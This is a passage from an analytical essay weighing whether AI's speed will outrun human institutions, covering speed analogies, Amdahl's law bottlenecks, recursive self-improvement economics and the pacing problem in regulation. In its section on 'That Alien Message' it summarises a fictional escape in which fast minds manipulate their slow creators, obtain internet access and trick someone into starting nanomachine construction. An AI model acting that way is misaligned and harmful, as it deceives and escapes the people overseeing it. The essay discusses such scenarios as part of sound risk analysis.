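Go is probably the best evidence that thinking time alone can replace history. But Go has fixed rules, and a computer can tell who won, so a program can learn the game without observing the outside world. People could not work out which plants would grow in a dry valley, or what causes malaria, without such observation. Rao also writes that AI systems can log experience at "decades per week", which would be a ratio of at least 500. That describes how fast a system can learn in training, not how fast it operates once in use.

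AI systems also have an advantage in sharing. An article in the magazine Skeptic says that they can communicate directly and without distortion, and that their developers can easily update them. "Without distortion" is an overstatement for agents that coordinate by writing messages, since they can misread a message, as people can. The point about updates is more convincing, because new copies don't each need training.

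People could not share in all of these gains. A contributor to *How is this not a surface analogy?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, imagines AI systems that trade improvements to their own minds. A person could buy what their economy produced but could not install a better cortex or faster neurons.

People can, however, learn what a fast thinker has found without repeating the thinking. Rao argues that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen did this by growing up playing against computers, which gave him far more experience than he could have gained from human opponents. A student can learn in an afternoon a proof that took mathematicians a century to find. The comparison perhaps fails most clearly here, because prehistoric people had nobody from the future to teach them. How much learning from AI helps depends on whether AI systems and their owners share what they find, and whether people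 have time to learn the parts that matter.

### Old instincts and new technology

In 2009, the biologist Edward O. Wilson said that humanity's real problem was its combination of "paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology". He considered this terrifically dangerous and thought it was approaching a crisis. He was not talking about how fast machines think, and the problem he described would remain even if every AI system slowed to human speed.

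If prehistoric people had brains much like ours, we can learn little about faster minds from their history, which undermines the claim about thinking time. But the same similarity supports Wilson's remark, because it means that people now face modern weapons and markets with fears and loyalties that evolved in small bands of hunter-gatherers.

Wilson exaggerates in calling institutions medieval. Parliaments and universities have medieval roots, but people have reformed them many times since, which they can't do with their emotions. His remark about institutions is a broad version of the pacing problem, the tendency of law and regulation to change more slowly than the technology they govern. It supports the premise that institutions are too slow, but not the premise that AI systems are fast.

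Morris bases his version of the comparison on the pace of social change. For his book *Why the West Rules—For Now*, he built an index of how developed societies are. He told 80,000 Hours that the score rose by about 900 points between the Ice Age and modern times. If it kept rising at the recent rate, it would reach about 5,000 within a century, so the next hundred years would bring more than four times as much change as the whole period since the Ice Age.

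Morris finds it hard to say what such a world would be like, and he used an imaginary conversation to explain why. Someone tells a hunter-gatherer that the economy will become 30 times bigger. The hunter-gatherer can understand the number easily enough, but not that it will mean ploughs, permanent villages, new diseases and kings. Wiblin pointed out that a growth rate of 3.5% a year has about this effect in a single century:

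1.035^100 ≈ 31

If the growth rate tripled, as it has at least once before, the economy would grow by a factor of about 22,000.

On this version, people living today would be prehistoric compared with their own great-grandchildren, even if no AI system ever thought faster than a person. Morris does not treat his projection as a forecast. He says there is every reason to doubt that recent trends will continue in a straight line, and notes that development has sometimes stagnated or fallen for centuries. The hunter-gatherers' descendants also had thousands of years to get used to farming, and the same amount of change within one lifetime would be much harder to manage.

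### Slow-motion films

The AI researcher Andrew Critch instead uses a slow-motion film to show what it would be like to share the world with a faster mind. Over about twelve years of explaining how AI might destroy humanity, he found that when he told people one story of how it could happen, they thought of a way to prevent that outcome and stopped worrying. So he first showed them about 30 seconds of a film in which people hardly move, then asked them to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world act ten million times faster than people. People would look like plants or rocks to such systems.

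Critch tried this on about 30 people and showed the film to around half of them. Everyone seemed more thoughtful after he compared people to plants, but those who had seen the film also seemed to spend considerably more time coming up with their own ideas about how things could go wrong. This is very weak evidence, because Critch judged the reactions himself and doesn't say how he decided who would see the film. A misleading film could also make people think about disasters as much as an accurate one would.

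Several people who discussed the method with Critch raised this last worry, that a film of motionless people suggests the AI system acts faster, when perhaps it only thinks faster. One gave the example of a military drone. A moving object's energy rises with the square of its speed, so a drone that flew 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy, however quickly its controller made decisions. Another objected that the film makes AI look like just a fast person, and so hides the ways it might see the world differently.

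The replies were fairly good too. A fast system could hold thousands of conversations at once and give each its full attention, so it might get a lot done through people even if each of them stayed slow. If waiting for people slows an AI system down, anyone who cuts people out gains an advantage over competitors who don't. One participant imagined a war or a business rivalry in which one side gets only four days for every year the other gets, a ratio of about 91. The slower side could hardly make up for that by keeping its plans secret.

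Someone else questioned how much the film had been slowed. If the camera took 1,300 frames a second and the film shows 50, the factor is only

1,300 / 50 = 26

This is close to the ratio of 23 for writing, so the film may fairly represent how fast present systems write. It does not represent a ratio of ten million well, because a two-minute film would then cover only 12 microseconds and nobody would visibly move.

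A thought experiment with a similar ratio leaves out the physical side. In it, a person is awake for only one day each month while everyone else carries on as usual. After twelve waking days, the sleeper has a year of news, new laws and new products to catch up on, and would fall hopelessly behind though as clever as anyone else. But the effect depends on the rest of the world being fast. If only one neighbour lived 30 times faster, the sleeper could probably still follow the news.

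### An alien message

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is the most elaborate of these comparisons. It describes people living in a computer simulation, where the average IQ is 140. The stars begin to flicker, sending one bit each second, and stop after about a month and a half and some four million bits. People recognise the message as a picture and spend ten years on it before the next one arrives. The pictures are successive frames of a video from the simulation's makers. Over the decades, people work out the physics of the makers' universe, which has more dimensions of space than their own.

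The makers are slow and not very bright. The people inside study their psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and read their scientific papers. They then trick someone into mixing vials that arrive by post, which starts the construction of tiny machines. This takes three days for the makers and half a billion years for the people inside:

500,000,000 × 365 / 3 ≈ 61 billion

The ratio in the story is thus about 6,000 times as large as the ten million that Critch used.

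The story does not isolate the effect of speed, because the fast side is also smarter and consists of many minds. Yudkowsky also meant it to illustrate how much a good enough thinker could learn from very little data. He claims that a superintelligence watching a video of a falling apple would consider Einstein's theory of general relativity by the third frame. If he is right, an AI system would need far fewer experiments than human scientists do, which would weaken one of the main objections to the claim about thinking time. But a story can't be evidence for this, since its author decides how much the data reveals. Even in the story, the fast side learns a lot from the slow side's experiments and needs the slow side's laboratories to act.

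### Apes and ants

Comparisons with animals are mostly about ability rather than speed of thought. An example is what people who work on AI call the gorilla problem, which Campanella (2024) describes. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of gorillas gave rise by chance to the line that led to humans, who developed much bigger brains and came to dominate the world. The worry is that people will be in the gorillas' position once they build something smarter than themselves.

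Vinding argues that a leap like the one from chimpanzees to people can't happen twice. Chimpanzees have no symbolic language and no technology that improves from one generation to the next. People have both, and a species can acquire them for the first time only once. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who says goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly at all. People can think abstractly, and they already have sciences of mind that apply to minds more capable than their own.

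Vinding also attributes most of the leap to culture, because it took place between early humans and modern ones. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky asks how much of the leap should be credited to greater individual intelligence. If most of it came from culture, one better mind would not repeat the leap alone, but a large population of AI systems that share what they learn might.

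Vinding is less convincing when he uses chess to argue that there isn't much room above the best people. On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, a beginner has about 300 points and Carlsen's record is 2,882. Estimates for a perfect player are around 3,600. The distance from beginner to champion is therefore more than three times the distance from champion to perfection. But the standard formula for the champion's expected score against the perfect player gives

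1 / (1 + 10^(718/400)) ≈ 0.016

The champion would score less than 2% of the available points, so a gap that looks small on the scale can still mean losing almost every game.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. This is a fair criticism of any ladder that runs from ants through apes and people to AI, and Vinding notes that chimpanzees beat people at some tests of working memory. But a system can win a contest without ranking higher on a single scale, as long as it is better at the things the contest requires.

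Ants usually appear in this discussion as victims of indifference. Harris warns that AI might treat people as people treat ants, and the HackerNoon writer adds that people leave ants alone until the ants get in the way. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer instead assumes that humans serve the ants, and asks what the ants could sensibly tell them to do.

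Conitzer answers with a series of imaginary memoirs. In one, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but never study disease, so they can do nothing when the colonies start to die. In another, humans understand the fungus that is killing the ants but are only allowed to give advice, and they can't explain infection to an ant. In a third, humans enjoy killing anteaters so much that they breed them on farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants could not have forbidden this in advance, because they have no concept of a farm.

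An ant that thought about anteater farms for a thousand years would presumably be no closer to understanding them. Vinge similarly doubted that running a dog's mind faster would give it human insight. The ants face a gap in understanding, whereas the sleeper who wakes once a month faces a speed gap and could catch up if everyone else stopped for a while.

Conitzer separates these cases himself. He says an AI system might simply "outspeed" people, or operate on a much larger scale, while still understanding the world less well than they do in some ways. This could happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. He also considers an AI system that understands every subject about as well as a talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions, but only with a lot of effort and help, and they would mainly lack time.

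Conitzer and Vinding disagree about whether people would ever face a real gap in understanding. Vinding thinks that physics, economics and game theory already let people grasp the general principles that any future intelligence must obey. Conitzer doubts that people can understand everything important, and suggests that quantum physics may be near the limit of what they can understand, since a century of work has produced little intuitive understanding of it. Physicists nevertheless use quantum theory to make very accurate predictions, so people may be able to work with ideas they can't picture.

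The distinction matters because pausing an AI system, or assigning more people to check its work, can reduce a speed gap but may do nothing for a gap in understanding. However, a large enough speed gap can have much the same effect as a gap in understanding. If an AI system writes a hundred years' worth of clear reports every year, a person could understand any one of them but could never read most of them. Vinding's general principles would not help much with this, because someone can know how economies work without knowing what is in a report they haven't read.

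## What limits the speed of events

Premise 2 of the speed argument is that fast work makes consequential events come faster. This is probably true to some extent, but how much faster depends mostly on the steps that stay slow. For example, if an AI system writes a hundred years' worth of reports in a year, but every proposal in them has to wait for a laboratory, a building permit or a vote, it will not bring a hundred years' worth of change.

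### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. The same reasoning applies to any process made of steps. Let p be the share of the original time that goes on steps AI can speed up, and let s be the factor by which it speeds them up. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a project takes nine weeks of desk work and one week of waiting for laboratory results, so p, the fraction that AI can speed up, is 0.9. If AI does the desk work 100 times faster, the nine weeks shrink to about 15 hours, but the week of waiting remains. The whole project goes about 9 times faster, and it could not go more than 10 times faster even if the desk work took no time.

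The table gives the overall speed-up for three of the ratios from the debate about thinking speed: 23 (a current model's writing compared with speech), 100 (a round figure), and ten million (the hardware ratio).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up (p) | s = 23 | s = 100 | s = 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 7.2 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 22.5 | 91 | 1,000 |

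If AI speeds up only half of the work, the overall speed is nearly the same whether it thinks 23 times or ten million times as fast as a person. Disagreements about premise 2 are therefore mostly about p, the share of the work that AI speeds up, which nobody has measured for the whole economy.

A ninefold speed-up is still large. A government that expected nine years to prepare for a change would have one. Forecasts of a century of progress in a decade require a p of at least 0.9, which is high but not absurd for work that people do mainly at desks.

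The formula also applies only if the steps stay the same, and they may not. If desk work takes almost no time, researchers can run a thousand simulations to choose the most useful experiment, and so need fewer experiments. But they could also write many more proposals, which would lengthen the queue for the laboratory.

### Experiments, construction and permission

The best-known account of these slow steps is Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote it to describe how much good AI could do, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the obstacles. He asked about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more anyone achieves with more intelligence when everything else stays the same. For example, a tenth cook adds little to a kitchen with one oven, however talented that cook is.

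*Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an interactive simulator based on the essay, lists his five limiting factors. Experiments take time. Some problems need new data that nobody can produce instantly. Some systems are intrinsically complex. People may resist a change or be essential to the process. Physical laws set hard limits.

These factors limit speed in different ways. Finding out whether a vaccine still protects people after five years takes five years, although choosing a better vaccine would avoid some failed trials. Intrinsic complexity limits weather forecasting, because small errors in today's measurements grow until they spoil the forecast, and a much cleverer forecaster would gain only a little more warning. More thought would help in both cases, but with sharply diminishing returns.

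Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly and to find ways around many of the obstacles over time, but he thinks factors other than intelligence will eventually limit its effects. His critics reply that nobody can confidently rule out a far more capable system finding a way to speed up or avoid a given step. They have a point about steps that are needed only because researchers lack some piece of knowledge. If a blood test taken after a month could reliably predict protection after five years, the trial would need only a month. But researchers would first have to show that the test is reliable, which would presumably take at least one slow trial.

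Construction projects often need permission too, including the data centres that AI companies build. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from The Economist showing that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Developers cancelled projects worth $85 billion over three years. A language model can draft a planning application in minutes, but drafting it faster does not persuade the neighbours to agree to it.

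These cancellations have not obviously slowed AI so far, since a company can often build somewhere else. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. That is fast for heavy industry, but factories and power companies set that rate, and faster thinking raises it only indirectly.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most developed case against premise 2. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and argue that AI will change society roughly as those did, with large effects that take decades to arrive.

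In his slides on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as large language models. Companies then turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early adopters use the products, for example to make simple apps for themselves. Finally, people and organisations adapt, perhaps by coming to expect software made for each individual. Narayanan sees speed limits at every stage, including the time people need to learn by doing, safety requirements, the habits of organisations, and laws and norms. METR's time horizons measure the pace of only the first stage, the development of methods.

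Electrifying factories shows why the later stages take so long. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained fairly little. The big gains came decades later, after they had rearranged whole factories around many small motors. They had to try out new layouts, retrain workers and wait for old buildings to wear out, and a better motor would not have sped this up much.

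Executives' reports fit this picture. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Yotzov and others of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Their reports are more informative than their forecasts, because they know more about their own firm's past than about AI's future. But those three years include a long period when the tools were much weaker than they are now.

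Some critics of Narayanan and Kapoor objected that AI spreads much faster than electricity did, since anyone with a browser can use a new model on the day of its release. In a companion essay published in September 2025, the two replied that access can be instant while meaningful integration still takes time. They also explained why they could find so little common ground with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and overtakes humanity within a few years. The two sides make different assumptions about whether capability or adoption drives events. The next model matters most if capability does, but it may matter less than how offices are reorganised if adoption does.

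The argument has two weak points. First, even if the effects have been gradual so far, they may not stay gradual, and AI may differ from earlier technologies in other ways. Second, a capable AI system could help a factory reorganise around it, which an electric motor could not do. It could plan the new layout, write the training course and help the manager persuade the board. How much time this would save depends on whether organisations are slow because they lack good plans or because people have to accept them, and most large organisations seem to have both problems.

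### Writing code and releasing software

Software development is the best place to test these claims, because programmers have used AI heavily for several years and their work leaves a record at each stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant site for storing and sharing code. They compared three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work while the developer watches; and agents that work alone and submit the result.

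The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because a developer from the same year might have been using AI privately, which would have hidden part of the effect. It then measured how far each developer's weekly output rose above their own earlier average. As a check, the same analysis was run on two products unrelated to AI and showed very small effects, so busy spells do not seem to explain the gains measured for the AI tools.

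The table shows the combined effect of all three generations, from the smallest unit of work to the largest. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a pull request asks other developers to review changes and merge them into the project. A release is a packaged version of the software.

| Output per developer | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
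| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. If Amdahl's law applied exactly, with code-writing sped up 17.3 times and releases 1.3 times, writing code would have been about a quarter of the work of producing a release (p ≈ 0.24). This is only a rough guide, since a longer program isn't necessarily a better one.

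Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI-assisted work and the human effort that follows it. This number, σ, describes how easily one input can replace the other, and a value below one means that each is of limited use without the other. In their model, even an unlimited supply of code can raise the output of the next stage by no more than a factor of

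(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Here θ is the percentage by which the stage's output rises when supply from the previous stage rises by 1%. With σ = 0.5, the ceiling becomes 1/(1 − θ), the same form as in Amdahl's law, and a θ of 0.9 gives a factor of 10. With the estimated σ of 0.25, the same θ gives a factor of only about 2.2, so human steps may hold back a process more than Amdahl's law suggests. But the formula keeps human effort at the later stage fixed, whereas developers who write less code themselves can spend more time on reviews and releases.

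Demirer and colleagues also looked at four software marketplaces: the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in the Apple and Chrome stores. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps fail to reach even a modest audience. Either many of the additional apps are poor, or users need time to discover the good ones. The data don't show which, but either way the additional apps have so far changed little for users.

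Several features of the study could make the bottleneck look tighter than it is. It covers public projects, not the private software that companies write for themselves. It counts releases but doesn't measure their size, so a developer who still releases once a month but now includes three times as many features shows no gain. The release analysis also excludes most developers, because they had released nothing in the weeks before they adopted a tool. Everyone in the study adopted their tools by the end of 2025, before the much more capable agents of 2026.

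### AI research on AI

AI research could be an exception to the slow spread that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A developer can use a new model internally as soon as it exists, without waiting for customers or regulators, to help build a better one. Good imagined this loop, but it does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, since each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, ask when the loop would become strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They mean that AI's own contribution would make progress speed up even if nobody added researchers or computing power. Their condition is a product of three elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

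(return to research) × (response of research to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms) > 1

They set the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. (An algorithm is twice as efficient if it needs half the computing power to train an equally capable model.) For the last term, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, and arrive at 6.5. The middle term must then exceed

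1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

Each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by about 15%.

To estimate the actual gain, they start from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and studies did not clearly show that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff, in a survey about another recent model, reported that AI made them four times as productive, which gives

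4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues also think that the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a doubling over 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

The result is less secure than the difference between 9% and 15% suggests. Cunningham and colleagues assume in their calculation that the efficiency of algorithms grows threefold a year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. Changing only that number would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The gain per point is probably also rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026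 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

Falling short of the threshold would not make progress slow, because the condition applies to a hypothetical case where computing power and the number of researchers stop growing, and both are now growing quickly.

Measurements at Anthropic suggest a similar pattern. Engineers there merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the GitHub study shows how little of such an increase may reach the final product. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks) reported no sustained doubling of the company's pace that could be attributed to AI. This is compatible with METR's very uncertain estimate that the pace there roughly doubled, because METR attributed only about 80% of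 the acceleration to AI, which alone would make the pace about 1.8 times as fast.

Computing power is the most plausible bottleneck in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power for experiments in 2024, and only 10% for the final training of models. A thousand additional AI researchers would have to share the same chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether more research labour can make up for scarce computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

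Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, and that AI can improve the efficiency of only one of them. If the computing costs of the two add up, overall efficiency A depends on their separate efficiencies as follows:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both processes start out equally efficient and AI makes the second infinitely efficient, overall efficiency only doubles. This is Amdahl's law again, with p = 0.5. AI would have to start improving the first process before rapid progress could resume.

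Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, give bottlenecks less weight. In their simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model approaches infinity at a definite date. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. That condition is much of what is in dispute, since critics such as Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will take over the remaining tasks quickly.

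*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds a limit that economic models tend to leave out: the time it takes to produce each improved model. Growth can approach infinity within a finite time only if this time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If the first improved model took 12 months, the next 6, the next 3, and so on, infinitely many generations would fit into two years. But if training and testing always took at least 3 months, there could be at most four generations a year. Progress could still be very fast, especially if each generation brought a larger improvement than the last.

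AI companies also depend on the outside world for money. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that people overestimate how far internal use of AI lets a company avoid the delays of deployment, because companies have strong incentives to get their models permitted and adopted across the economy. This argument is reasonable for a race that lasts many years, but less persuasive for a burst of a few months, which a company could pay for with money it had already raised.

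### Where there are few slow steps

AI can speed up nearly all of the work behind events that involve no laboratory, building site or committee. That work is most likely to be purely digital, such as copying files, sending messages or searching a program for security flaws.

Even fully digital work slows down when it needs people's approval. The software in the GitHub study was entirely digital, but people still had to review the code and decide when to publish it. The fastest events need nobody's agreement. Criminals who break into a computer network don't need a building permit or have to satisfy customers, so the need for permission and consent slows legitimate projects far more than it slows attacks.

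AI can also take over steps that people do now. Under Amdahl's law, raising p, the share of the work that is sped up, from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts the maximum speed-up from 10 to 100. Each generation of coding tools reached further along the process. Autocomplete raised releases by 10%, while all three generations together raised them by 30%. In the model that Demirer and colleagues use, a modest improvement near the end of the process can increase the final output more than a huge one at the start, because fewer human steps come after it. An AI system that could review code reliably might therefore matter more than one that writes it ten times faster.

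People will not hand over every step just because a machine can do it. A patient may want a doctor to approve an operation, and citizens may want to elect those who govern them, even if a machine would decide faster. These steps are slow partly because people value taking part in them. Whether people can keep these steps when competitors remove theirs depends more on control than on technology.

Narrow acceleration could still be dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, and expect it in work that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. They warn that a sudden increase in capability would leave less time to put safeguards in place, and that even a small technical lead could turn into a large difference in power. These dangers could arise even if hospitals and farms changed no faster than they do now. Someone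 could use AI to disable a country's payment system while its economy was growing at 2% a year.

Bottlenecks can also make such an event worse, because they slow the response. Suppose that attackers need ten days to turn a newly published software flaw into a working attack, and that defenders need nine to write a repair, test it and persuade people to install it. The defenders finish a day early. Now suppose that AI makes all of the attackers' work 100 times faster, but only half of the defenders'. The attack is ready in 2.4 hours and the repair in about four and a half days, so the attackers finish first even though the defenders are twice as fast as before.

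## How fast institutions decide

Premise 3 of the speed argument is that people and institutions need time to choose well, and nobody can speed them up enough. A ministry that takes a year to respond is fast enough for a problem that grows over ten years but too slow for one that ends within days.

### The stages of a decision

An institution has to notice a problem, understand it, agree on a response and carry it out. It then has to find out whether the response worked and correct it if it didn't. These stages overlap, but any of them can cause delay, and a tool that speeds up one may not speed up the others.

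| Stage | What can shorten it | What tends to stay slow |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Incident reports, automatic monitoring | Harm that takes years to appear |
| Understanding | Analysis, simulation, similar past cases | Experiments and long trials |
| Agreeing | Faster drafting and translation | Bargaining, hearings, notice periods, elections |
| Acting | Powers and plans prepared beforehand | Hiring, training, compliance by thousands of firms |
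| Correcting | Review dates, rules that officials may amend | Waiting for results, people who depend on the first decision |

General Motors, for example, lost years at the second stage. Its engineers knew by 2005 that the ignition switch in some of its cars could slip out of position and cut the engine while someone was driving. The company treated this as an inconvenience to customers because the staff handling it did not realize that the airbags would also stop working. It began a recall only in February 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. Nobody had told the board what the problem was, so a quicker board would have made little difference.

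Other delays are deliberate. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) mention the US Food and Drug Administration's December 2020 meeting on whether to authorise the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. It took place almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the agency has to give at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Better analysis can't shorten a notice period, but a legislature could by changing one number in the law. Outsiders would then have less time to read the evidence and object.

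Agreeing is probably the hardest of the five stages to speed up without changing what the institution is. An AI system can draft a bill and summarise ten thousand public comments overnight. But members of parliament who represent people with opposed interests still have to settle on something most of them can accept, and they may need to return to their constituencies to find out what voters think.

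### The pacing problem

Slow agreement is one cause of the pacing problem, the lag of law behind technology. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) used the term to cover two claims, that science and technology had sped up in recent decades and that legal and ethical oversight had slowed down. Marchant's chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, describes legislation as often gridlocked and regulation as frequently ossified, and adds that some people call the pace of court proceedings glacial. As a result, in his view, some problems stay under increasingly outdated rules and others have no meaningful oversight.

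The second claim, that oversight has slowed down, is harder to establish than the first, but the argument can do without it. A legislature that works exactly as fast as it did fifty years ago will still fall further behind if the technology speeds up. If a round of lawmaking takes T months and the quantity of interest doubles every d months, then during that round it grows by a factor of

2^(T/d)

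To keep this factor below four, the legislature has to finish within two doubling times. If the quantity doubles every seven months, as METR's time horizon did on average from 2019 to 2025, the legislature has 14 months. If it doubles every four months, the legislature has eight, and few legislatures pass a major law that quickly.

Courts also start late, because they normally wait for someone to sue, usually after someone has been harmed. Record companies sued Napster, a service for sharing music files, in December 1999, about six months after its launch. It went offline in July 2001. By then many of its users were moving to programs with no central server to shut down. The US Supreme Court did not rule on the companies behind two of those programs until 2005.

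But the same court decided *Bush v. Gore*, which settled the 2000 presidential election, one day after hearing it. Judges can also order a temporary halt within days, before they fully understand the dispute, and work out over the following months who was right. This is sensible when a pause would do little damage and the harm it prevents might be permanent, but it can be badly unfair to a defendant who turns out to have done nothing wrong.

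### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem that faster lawmaking would not solve. Early in the life of a technology, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*), because companies have invested in the technology, workers have trained for it and customers have arranged their lives around it. A government may therefore write the wrong rule if it acts at once, but waiting to learn more may leave it unable to enforce the right one.

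The legal scholar Edward Parson reviewed some forty years of environmental and safety regulation in *Social Control of Technological Risks* and found that, in practice, control often catches up with a technology. Countries started to clean up cars only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. Those who want stricter rules tend to lose the first political fight or two, but their position gets stronger over time, because the damage becomes more visible as the industry grows and engineers show that cleaner methods work. Parson cites estimates that pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 people in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after tighter controls.

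That was only a limited success, since a great many people died while the rules were catching up. Parson adds the condition that nature must not collapse suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. On the speed argument, regulators caught up because the reaction window stayed open for decades.

Parson sorts risks by how well societies have handled them. Societies have done well with new technologies that do harm in familiar ways, since a chemist can predict what a new engine's exhaust will do without understanding the engine. They have also done well with complex systems that have strong precautions built in, such as airliners and nuclear power stations. Nobody could calculate every way a reactor might fail, but there were few reactors, competent organisations ran them, and engineers could add layers of protection. Societies have done worse with newly discovered kinds of harm, with risks that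 depend on how people respond to an invention, and with capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define.

General-purpose AI has many of the traits that make a technology hard to regulate. It is hard to define, and much of the harm it might do depends on who uses it and for what. It resembles nuclear power in one respect, because only a few companies train the most capable models and a government could supervise them closely. The comparison no longer holds once a company publishes a model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

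Faster development makes the dilemma worse if it shortens the time between "too early to know" and "too late to change". Whether it does depends on how quickly people adopt the technology, because a technology becomes entrenched when people come to rely on it, rather than when it is first released. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations take decades to adapt to AI, governments may have longer to learn than the release dates suggest. But harms that arise only from widespread use would then also take longer to appear.

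Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, but Genus and Stirling point out that scholars discuss them far less often than they quote the dilemma itself. The remedies include keeping several technical options open, choosing technologies that still perform tolerably when someone has made a mistake, and managing entrenchment so that decisions stay correctable. A tax office that keeps enough trained staff to process returns by hand can drop a faulty AI system within a week. An office that dismissed them all to save money may have to keep the faulty system for a year. The first office recovers sooner because its mistake is easier to undo, even though it notices the fault and decides what to do no faster than the second. For an institution that can't decide much faster than it does now, making mistakes easier to undo may be the best available way to gain speed.

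### A century in a decade

To show what would happen if technology sped up far more than institutions did, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the discoveries, inventions and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 all happening in the ten years after 1925. In this timeline, astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima about three months later. A government that began a four-year term at the start of 1925 would face the Great Depression, the world war, the atomic bomb and the Cuban Missile Crisis before the next election.

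That crisis, in October 1962, brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. It lasted 13 days. In the compressed century it lasts

13 × 24 / 10 ≈ 31 hours

President John F. Kennedy gets 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev. Vasili Arkhipov, an officer on a Soviet submarine, has less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

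The president's brother Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would have taken a course "quite different and filled with far more risks". The history of the crisis supports him. Many of the president's advisers at first favoured air strikes, but six days after learning of the missiles he announced a naval blockade instead. Nobody in Washington knew that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons. In the compressed century, those six days would last about 14 hours, less than the 24 Robert Kennedy had in mind.

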